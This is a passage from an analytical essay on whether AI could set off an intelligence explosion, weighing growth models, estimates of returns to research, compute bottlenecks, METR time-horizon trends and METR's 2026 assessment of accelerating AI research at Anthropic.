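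Good's argument needs a further premise about the size of the improvements. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better, which designs one that is 5% better than itself, and so on, with the percentage gain halving each time. Every machine designs a better machine, as Good said it would, but none of them is ever more than about 21% better than the first.

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers proposed a proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine 10% more intelligent than its designer can design one at least 10% more intelligent than itself, the gains don't shrink. Chalmers thought they would probably grow, citing Alan Turing as an example. He considered the difference in intelligence between Turing and an average person small, but Turing designed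 a computer and the average person designed nothing important.

Even if the thesis is true, the result depends on how long each generation takes. If each machine is 10% better and takes six months to produce, intelligence grows by 21% a year, which is ordinary exponential growth. If each machine also works 10% faster than its designer, the generations get shorter and infinitely many fit into five and a half years. Ord proves more generally that growth cannot reach infinity at a finite date unless the time per generation shrinks toward zero. With a fixed generation time, growth could still be faster than exponential if the gains per generation kept rising. But Ord expects any such period to end once developers can't shorten the generations further, and training a large model currently takes months.

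In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021), then at Open Philanthropy, makes the case for runaway growth across the whole economy. He defines explosive growth as growth in world output of more than 30% a year by 2100, about ten times the present rate. This definition concerns only how fast output grows. An economy whose growth rate jumped to 30% and stayed there would be growing exponentially, although getting there from 3% would require a period of runaway growth.

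Davidson mainly argues that AI could restore the feedback loop between people and ideas in Kremer's population model. He thinks this loop broke around 1880, when birth rates in rich countries began to fall. AI systems that could replace human workers would restore the link between output and the number of researchers, because an economy can use its output to build more computers, much as it once used food to support more people.

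Davidson also tried this assumption in models that economists built to explain steady growth since 1900. These models normally have diminishing returns to equipment. In an example from Open Philanthropy's summary of the report, the first billion good laptops would make many workers more productive, but after ten billion nobody would be left to use another. If AI could supply both the machine and the work of using it, that limit would disappear, and the models often predict explosive growth.

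The last argument is from ignorance. World growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, and a few hundred more to reach 3%. Davidson thinks it would be strange to rule out another increase when we don't have a good understanding of why these happened. He gives a probability of at least 10% to explosive growth this century, and at least 25% to growth slowing enough that by 2100 the world economy takes about 50 years to double. Economists in a survey he cites were much more doubtful about fast growth. All of them thought it at least 90% likely that growth in output per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100, though nobody had asked them to consider advanced AI.

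### Harder ideas

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) disputes the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that the whole case for it depends on growth assumptions for which nobody has given enough evidence. He sets aside weaker claims about the economy, which he considers highly contentious but worth taking seriously, so not all of his objections apply to Davidson.

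He thinks Chalmers's evidence is especially thin because it is a single comparison from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with the ability to design machines, since some of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than Turing and designed no computers. Chalmers allows his argument to be restated in terms of some other ability, but then the example looks worse, because Turing's ability to design computers was far above average. These objections seem right, and they leave the proportionality thesis without support, although they don't refute it.

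Thorstad's main objection is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the fish near the surface are caught first. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. He argues that using AI researchers wouldn't help much, because the problems themselves are hard, whoever works on them.

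Davidson replies that the growth models already include this. Ideas get harder to find whenever *φ* is below 1, but growth can still run away if *λ* is large enough. To check whether it is, economists use the ratio *λ*/(1 − *φ*), the return to research. For *φ* below 1, this ratio exceeds 1 exactly when *φ* + *λ* does. When technology and research effort both grow steadily, the ratio is also the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of research effort, so economists can estimate it from the two growth rates without knowing either exponent.

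Thorstad's own example of Moore's law is awkward for his argument. Between 1971 and 2014, the density of chips doubled about 20 times while research effort rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. The return to research was therefore nearly 5. If denser chips had supplied research effort in proportion to their density, growth would have run away, even though this is one of the best-known cases of ideas getting harder to find. For the American economy as a whole, the same calculation gives a return of about a third, which is far too low for runaway growth. Whether AI research could produce runaway growth therefore depends heavily on which of the two it resembles.

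Part of the objection still holds, because the return may not stay high for long. Thorstad grants that falling research productivity may not prevent a small advance beyond present knowledge, but he doubts that research can improve AI by many orders of magnitude. The equation treats *φ* as a constant. If *φ* falls as researchers use up the good ideas, growth could run away for a while and then slow down.

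### The work that AI can't do

Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks comes from the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, who studied economies in which machines take over some tasks and people keep the rest. Suppose a research project consists of ten tasks that each take a day, and AI can do nine of them. If it does them ten times as fast as people, the project takes 1.9 days and research is about five times as fast. If it does them a hundred times as fast, research is about nine times as fast. Even if it does them instantly, the tenth task still takes a day, so research is at most ten times as fast.

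The limit rises only when AI takes over more of the remaining work. Automating half of the tenth task would raise it from ten to 20. In the economists' model, as Davidson describes it, automating a fixed set of tasks boosts growth only temporarily. Growth stays faster only if more tasks are constantly being automated or if all of them are. He accepts that a few essential tasks might hold back growth, perhaps because people want a human to do them, as with care work. But firms might also find ways to do without those tasks, and a temporary boost could still be large.

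How tight the limit is depends on whether extra work on some tasks can make up for less work on others. In the ten-day project it can't. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives a formula for the more general case:

highest possible research output = human-only output × (1/h)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here *h* is the share of research tasks that only people can do, and *σ* measures how easily one task can substitute for another. With *h* at one-tenth and *σ* at 0, the limit is the tenfold increase in the example. If *σ* is instead 0.61, Tadepalli's baseline, the limit is about 370-fold. The bottleneck argument is correct in both cases, but in the second an enormous acceleration would come before the bottleneck mattered much. Nobody has measured *σ* well for AI research, and Tadepalli considers values from 0 to 0.83.

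### Physical limits and weak returns to computing

Thorstad next points to the limits that Moore's law has run into. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten atoms across, circuits overheat if engineers push too much power through them, and a new factory costs billions of dollars. He expects any other way of improving AI to have its own limits.

Growth will surely reach a limit eventually, but a limit matters only if it is close. Software has improved a great deal without smaller transistors. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026. They also explain how such progress could stall. Software that already runs at half its maximum possible efficiency can only get twice as efficient. And if two necessary processes use equal amounts of computing and AI nearly eliminates the computing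 needed for one, the total falls by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, an acceleration that dies out because AI helps with some parts of the problem and not others.

The remaining objection is that more computing power increases intelligence surprisingly little. Thorstad cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, in which exponential increases in computing power produced at best linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

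This is a good objection to treating processing power as a measure of intelligence. It is weaker against the idea equation, because research effort can rise exponentially while a test score rises linearly, just as the odds of winning at chess rise exponentially with a linear rise in rating. Cunningham and colleagues measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. As Thorstad would predict, the score rises by a constant amount, about 4.5 points, each time the computing used in training doubles. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling software efficiency has the same effect. If every point raised research effort by about 15%, those 4.5 points would roughly double it, and the loop would be at the threshold of sustaining itself. Linear gains in the score would rule out runaway growth only if research effort also rose linearly with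 the score.

### Estimates of the feedback

Cunningham and colleagues make a rough attempt to test whether a point on the index is really worth 15% more research effort. The score of Anthropic's models rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic staff were reporting that it made them four times as productive. Taken at face value, that is a gain of about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling efficiency would raise research effort by a little under half, but research effort would have to double for the loop to sustain itself.

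Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the true value further below the threshold. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and they expect the value of each point to be rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In November 2026, METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found that progress at Anthropic had sped up, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Progress should speed up as the feedback approaches the threshold, but it would also speed up if the feedback stayed below the threshold permanently.

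The 15% figure depends on a return to research of exactly 1, which Cunningham and colleagues get by assuming that software efficiency and research effort have both tripled every year. Tadepalli estimates the return separately and collects earlier estimates from other researchers.

*Estimated return to software research (above 1, growth would run away if AI did all the research; figures from Tadepalli)*

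| Basis of the estimate | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Tadepalli's own estimate is in the bottom row. The efficiency of AI software has risen about 2.5-fold a year, and the staff of leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year, which gives a return barely above 1. Earlier estimates mostly used the computing power needed to train a model. Tadepalli prefers the computing power needed to run one, because that determines how many AI researchers a given stock of computers can supply. But the data for this are poor and come from few models over a short period, so he pools them with estimates based on training.

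His model also requires AI to take over the remaining human tasks fast enough. He estimates this speed from METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He attributes a little under half of that growth to better software and the rest to more computing. Given the distribution of task lengths in METR's tests, each time the horizon doubles, AI can do about 60% of the work that only people could do before. The resulting return is 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. However, METR chose its 96 tasks for testing AI, and nobody knows whether real research has the same mix of short and long tasks.

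Runaway growth needs both returns to exceed 1. When Tadepalli drew all the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. He warns against reading this as a probability, since he chose the ranges to span the published evidence. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of draws. Runaway growth occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

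The result also depends on what counts as research effort. Tadepalli counts staff, but if he used Cunningham and colleagues' assumption that research effort, including computing for experiments, triples every year, his efficiency figure would give a return of about 0.84. The published estimates are close enough to the threshold that a reasonable change in definition can move them across it.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that the median AI researcher surveyed gave a 20% probability to explosive growth within two years of machines matching people at every task. The paper also describes the evidence on returns to software research as inconclusive, and later estimates haven't settled the question.

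### Computing for experiments

All of these estimates depend on an assumption about computing. AI researchers test their ideas by training models, so a laboratory with a million AI researchers and no spare chips would be unable to test many of their ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out how this limit affects the runaway condition.

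If extra thinking can replace computing, for instance through better-designed experiments, the condition is still that *φ* + *λ* exceeds 1. If it can't, the fixed stock of computing limits research effort however many AI researchers there are. Effort is then effectively constant, and growth runs away only if *φ* alone exceeds 1. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, since it would mean that a fixed number of human researchers could have set off the explosion on their own.

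Whitfill and Wu tried to find out which case applies by studying what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek spent between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. This gave an estimated substitutability of 2.58, where anything above 1 means that thinking can replace computing. But the companies' largest models also grew, so an experiment at close to full size used more computing every year. When Whitfill and Wu counted such experiments instead of the amount of computing, the estimate was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that thinking can't replace experiments at all.

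The two answers have opposite implications, and the data are too weak to choose between them, with only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu had to guess how much computing went into research, and they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took about 90% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024. An error in the assumed ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

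Computing could be a bottleneck in another way. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that better algorithms help large training runs much more than small ones. In the extreme case, better algorithms help only up to a limit set by the size of the training run. AI researchers working with a fixed stock of chips would then run out of useful improvements, even if they could keep inventing cleverer algorithms.

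In practice, the stock of chips isn't fixed. A company with better AI can earn or raise more money and buy more computing power. This loop already operates, but it is slower than the software loop because chips and data centres take time to build. It could still keep progress going after a software-only explosion had stalled.

### Looking for runaway growth in the economy

Runaway progress in AI research is different from the runaway change in society that the strong transformationalist predicts. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help to improve AI software, from the broad abilities that affect economic output. The feedback loop requires only the narrow ones. They consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near future, and expect it to favour work that is easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. Messier work might hardly speed up.

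In work published in 2021, the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of acceleration in the economy as a whole. He reasoned that if information technology were about to dominate economic growth, the statistics should already show signs of it. For example, productivity growth should be speeding up, and a rising share of national income should be going to the owners of capital. Most of his tests came out negative. Some measures had moved in the predicted direction, but much too slowly to suggest that a singularity was near.

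Davidson accepts that these results are a reason to doubt explosive growth within a couple of decades of 2021, but he thinks they reveal little about later dates. They may be weak evidence even about those first decades. Suppose an industry makes up 0.1% of the economy and doubles in size every year. In the first year it adds 0.1 percentage points to economic growth, too little to notice in national statistics. After six years it is more than 6% of the economy's original size, and its next doubling adds more than six percentage points. Nordhaus's tests can show that runaway growth has not yet reached the wider economy, but they could miss an explosion that began in a small industry until a few years before it became obvious.

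## Whether AI capabilities follow an exponential curve

A feedback loop strong enough to cause runaway growth should show up in tests of AI systems well before it shows up in national statistics. Forecasters most often cite METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. Most test scores stop at 100%, but task length has no upper limit, so a time horizon can in principle keep growing exponentially.

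### From task times to a horizon

METR times people with relevant expertise on software and machine learning tasks and gives AI models the same tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. (This Bloom works at METR and is not the economist.) A model with a two-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes a person two hours.

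The original 170 tasks came from three collections. One has 66 small steps that take a programmer seconds or minutes, another has software jobs lasting from minutes to many hours, and the third has research problems that occupy an expert for about a day. For each model, METR fits a curve to the successes and failures:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

*P* is the probability of success, *t* is the time people take to complete the task, and *h* is the model's 50% horizon. The constant *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% probability of success.

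*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's original figures for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. With these figures, *b* is about 0.8, and the resulting curve implies that GPT-5 should succeed 90% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes and 99% of the time only on tasks of about half a minute. GPT-5 is therefore much less useful for work that nobody will check than the two-hour figure suggests.

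This S-shaped curve describes one model's performance on tasks of different lengths and does not show growth levelling off over time. To measure growth, METR plots the logarithm of the leading models' horizons against their release dates and fits a straight line. A straight line on that chart means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time.

### What the doubling times show

In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gave a doubling time of a little over four months for models released since 2023. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at 3.6 months in November. These figures come from different periods and different sets of tasks, so they do not by themselves show that growth is steadily speeding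 up. The January revision makes it possible to separate the effect of the period from the effect of the tasks.

*Doubling time of the 50% time horizon, in days (METR)*

| Models included | Original 170 tasks | Revised 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onward | 196 | 196 (older estimates for the earliest models) |
| 2023 onward | 165 | 131 |
| 2024 onward | 109 | 89 |

Within each column, the doubling time is shorter for more recent models, which is evidence of acceleration because the tasks are nearly the same. But for the period from 2023 onward, changing the tasks alone shortened the doubling time by about a fifth. METR had added long tasks and removed or repaired some that were confusing or easy to cheat on. The November figure of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which lies between January's figures for models since 2023 and models since 2024, so it doesn't by itself show that growth has sped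 up again.

The horizons of individual models are much less certain than the trend. In January, METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR, gives the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model could already do most of the tasks, so few were hard enough to help locate its limit.

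In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long tasks take humans. METR averages the times of successful attempts and treats the result as exact. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. The trend holds because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time. An error that grows with task length would affect it. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, it would underestimate how long those tasks take a typical expert, and horizons would be doubling faster than METR reports. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

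### Rival curves through the same points

METR assumed exponential growth when it fitted a straight line to its data, but other curves can fit the same points. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, used a curve on which each doubling takes less time than the last. A reasonable argument for this is that going from one-minute to two-minute tasks may require more new skills than going from one-year to two-year projects, since someone who can manage a year's work can probably manage two.

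Such a curve reaches infinity at a finite date, which is normally a sign that an equation has failed. Infinity would be less absurd for time horizons, because an AI system with finite abilities might have no finite horizon if it did at least as well as people on tasks of every length.

The next table starts each curve at five hours, roughly the horizon of the best models at the end of 2025.

*Time horizon in hours under four growth curves, starting from five hours (illustrative calculation)*

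| Curve | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 7 months | 16 | 54 | 180 |
| Doubles every 4 months | 40 | 320 | 2,600 |
| First doubling takes 4 months, each later one 10% less | 52 | 2,100 | 19 million |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 50 hours | 24 | 44 | 49 |

These curves are easy to tell apart after three years, but the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is wide enough to contain all four one-year values. Better data can rule some of them out sooner. A reply to tdo pointed out that the *AI 2027* curve required an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5's was 25 minutes in August, so reaching four hours would have taken more than three doublings in under five months, and no model came close.

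Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani argue for an S-curve in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026). They fitted one to METR's data and found that its inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow, had already passed. They also proposed a model with separate curves for the base model's abilities and for the reasoning that developers add in later training. They say they aimed to show how fragile the exponential forecast is, rather than make their own forecast.

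The simple logistic fit hasn't held up well. A logistic curve reaches its inflection point at half its ceiling, so a time horizon that had passed that point at about five hours could never get much above ten. Soon afterwards, Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, though the interval extends down to 5.3, and in November METR still found rapid doubling. The two-part model is harder to dismiss. If reasoning training gave progress a temporary boost, growth could slow when that boost runs out, unless another technique replaces it. Modis and Kurzweil had the same disagreement, but over a few centuries of data rather than a few years.

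Another reason to expect a slowdown is that companies can't keep increasing their computing power at the present rate. Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), noticed that computing power and time horizons had both grown at steady rates since 2019. They built a model in which horizons grow in proportion to computing power, so slower growth in computing power would delay long horizons by years. But their model rules out progress that speeds up through software alone, which METR now thinks is happening at Anthropic.

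### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR's tasks come mostly from programming and machine learning. The Epoch Capabilities Index draws on many more tests. It gives each model a capability *C* and each test a difficulty *D*, and estimates all of them together from a formula of this kind:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The constant *a* sets how sharply scores on a test rise with capability. METR's formula has the same form, with the logarithm of the model's horizon in place of *C* and the logarithm of the task's length in place of *D*. If the index and the time horizon measure the same ability, a constant yearly gain in index points means that the time horizon grows exponentially.

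So a straight line on the index is no evidence against exponential growth and little evidence for it. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units like degrees Celsius. Unequal units could hide a change in the rate of progress or make one appear where there is none. But if several measures curved upward at about the same time, one badly made scale would be unlikely to explain it.

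The index has risen about twice as fast since 2024, when companies began training models to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three of four measures. All three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers automatically, and Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

On either scale, a single increase in slope means that growth switched from one exponential to a faster one. Runaway growth would require the slope to keep increasing. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist checked for this by looking at each company separately. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company's line was roughly straight before and after its single bend, and the industry's frontier did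 not speed up twice. On this reading, Anthropic got the same boost from reasoning training that OpenAI had got earlier, and coding assistants may have contributed little to it.

OpenAI has since published data on pretraining loss, which show a much sharper acceleration. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before developers train it for particular uses, so lower is better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss across 13 OpenAI models fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

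In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that a sevenfold jump may reflect accumulated progress arriving at once rather than the start of explosive growth. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president described the model it finished around March as two years of research arriving together. If this explanation is right, the chart would show a steep stretch and then a return to slower growth. The explanation fits the timing and can be tested against the next year or so of models.

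The loss data also conflict with the broader measures, which show no break of that size. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR has suggested that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, which the loss doesn't capture. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss also doesn't reflect the later stage of training by reinforcement learning. Models gain much of their programming skill in that stage, where they are rewarded for getting things right.

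### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The strongest evidence that AI is speeding up its own development comes from inside Anthropic. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff reviewed the company's data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use, and conducted about fifteen interviews. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

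Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other methods give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. One explanation for the lower figure is that the index understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later improvement. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests than its competitors do.

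The confidence interval reflects uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. That choice matters because the new trend might be a one-off jump rather than sustained faster growth. Anthropic introduced a larger family of models, called Mythos, partway through the period. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) found that a one-off jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate fits the data quite well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could support a single jump, but thinks that the unreleased models METR saw rule it out. Even dprkay's version includes a substantial lasting acceleration, so the disagreement is mainly over its size.

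METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thought that factors other than AI had mattered more in late 2025. These judgments contradict nostalgebraist's reading, but readers can't check them because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's own staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI.

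Anthropic's public position was also more cautious than its private one. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that one indicator in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by mid-July.

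### Cotra, the AI Futures Project and Davidson

People who accept METR's estimate still disagree about what it implies. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) begins with a three-step calculation of how much faster researchers must be working. Cotra did not work on the Anthropic investigation and had not seen the redacted material.

Progress comes partly from more computing and partly from better software. If the two normally contribute equally and computing grows no faster than before, software must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If software normally contributes twice as much as computing, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share, Cotra uses a range of two to three.

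Software progress depends on researchers' work and on computing for experiments. Suppose the two matter equally, so that the pace of progress rises with the square root of each. With computing fixed, doubling the pace takes four times as much research work, and tripling it takes nine times as much.

Faster research uses up easy ideas faster, so the speed-up has to keep increasing to hold the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates that Anthropic's researchers must now be getting about ten times as much done as they would without AI.

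Staff at Anthropic reported an average speed-up of about 12 times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to the calculated figure. The match deserves little weight because the staff figures came from informal emoji polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence. The calculated figure also depends on the assumption that progress rises with the square root of researchers' work. With an exponent of 0.7, the second step would give a range of about three to five instead of four to nine.

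Cotra then extrapolates from a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up researchers more, which produces better AI sooner. If this compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. The argument depends mostly on the assumption that the feedback is above the threshold for runaway growth, and published estimates of the feedback fall on both sides of that threshold.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project went further than Cotra and changed their forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The biggest single reason for the change was METR's report. Their milestone is a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it a 50% chance of happening before 2029. By November, all of them expected it in 2027, assuming that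 nobody deliberately slows development down. They also put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

They estimate that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone, or about 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 = 1.74). This is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They acknowledge that less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their own model had given a speed-up that large by November a probability of under 4%.

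The outcome was so unlikely under the model that it gives reason to doubt the model, the measurement or both. Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's error but reached no firm conclusion. They kept using the model, selecting the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median date of February 2027. Those futures were outliers, and if the model was wrong about the past year, it may also be wrong about how they continue. METR's measurement is uncertain too, with a range of 1.3 to 3, and someone who had trusted the model should lean toward the lower end.

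Their simpler methods don't use the model and still give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, so the forecast is more robust than the model behind it. One of these methods, a straight-line extrapolation, assumes no further acceleration. But most of them draw on the same few sources (METR's estimate, Anthropic's figures on automation and its staff's reports of their own productivity), so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

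In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson, who made his case for explosive economic growth five years earlier, accepts that AI will probably automate AI research sooner than he had thought. He treats whether progress will then keep accelerating as a separate question, while the other forecasters tend to combine the two. He divides the feedback into three links and examines what METR's report implies about each.

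The first link is from more capable AI to more research work. Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate rise in the index went with a large rise in useful work. The second link is from research work to total research effort, which includes experiments. A twofold speed-up with no faster growth in computing rules out the view that a shortage of computing makes extra work nearly useless. But the shortage could still limit progress later, which Davidson always considered the more plausible version of the view. The third link is from research effort to more capable AI, where he sees at most a small change.

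Davidson concludes that continued acceleration has become more likely but "still could go either way". This seems the best reading of the public evidence. METR compared one rate of progress before October 2025 with one rate after it, which can show that progress sped up but not that it is still speeding up. Davidson adds that full automation would probably make progress two or three times as fast even if acceleration did not continue, and he doubts that society could handle that.

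### Benchmarks and ordinary research

Even a reliable curve would describe only the kind of task that METR can grade. METR recently tried tasks that depend more on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Reinforcement learning helps most when a computer can mark the answer immediately. It is much harder to use when success is vague or slow to appear, as when a researcher chooses a new direction and learns a year later whether it was a good one. AI research needs both kinds of work, so time horizons on well-specified tasks could double many times while people still choose the direction of research.

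Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) argues that the gap is already enormous in everyday research. It compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For the same models at an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models from any company on September 1, the extrapolated horizon was 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

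OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), posted in September, announced that the company had built an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That description includes no success rate, so a system could fit it by sometimes finishing a three-day task while failing at many short ones. The November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), stresses how uneven performance remains. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports from the follow-up that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours and at 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of the time on complex code for running models.

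The 46% figure is compatible with Naam's 12 minutes, and together they help explain the gap. They imply a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, more than ten times the 80% horizon, whereas GPT-5's two horizons on METR's tasks differed by a factor of about five. Success in real research therefore seems to fall more gradually as tasks get longer, with many failures even on short ones. If newer models' benchmark curves resemble GPT-5's, the 33-fold gap would shrink to about 15-fold at a 50% success rate. That is still large, and 80% is the more relevant threshold for anyone who hopes to leave AI to do research alone.

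Naam answers three objections. One is that the Epoch index may be the wrong starting point. The long horizons in his comparison were converted from the models' index scores rather than measured by METR, so an error in the conversion would widen or narrow the gap. Another is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. This could explain part of the 133-fold gap, which is between the best model from any company and OpenAI's internal results, but not the 33-fold gap, which is between OpenAI's own models. Naam also complains that Anthropic has not published the comparable data that would settle the point.

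The third objection is that some real tasks are impossible. Researchers sometimes ask for things that can't be done or that they haven't described properly, whereas METR removes confusing tasks from its set. If 15% of requests were impossible, a model would need to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On a curve like GPT-5's, that would make the 80% horizon about five times shorter, which would explain much of the 33-fold gap. If 20% were impossible, the model would have no 80% horizon no matter how capable it was. But a research assistant also has to deal with badly described requests, so a measure that includes them may be a better guide to how much of the work AI can take over.

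Naam also claims that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied, which bears more directly on the shape of the curve. If this continued, AI would improve exponentially on benchmarks but only slowly at the work that is supposed to drive the feedback. But at METR's latest rate, the horizon would double little more than once in four months. The tasks may also have become harder, because researchers tend to give better agents harder work, and OpenAI said in September that its agents were taking on increasingly complex tasks. Distinguishing slow progress from harder tasks would require a much longer record on tasks of constant difficulty.

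## The case for weak transformationalism

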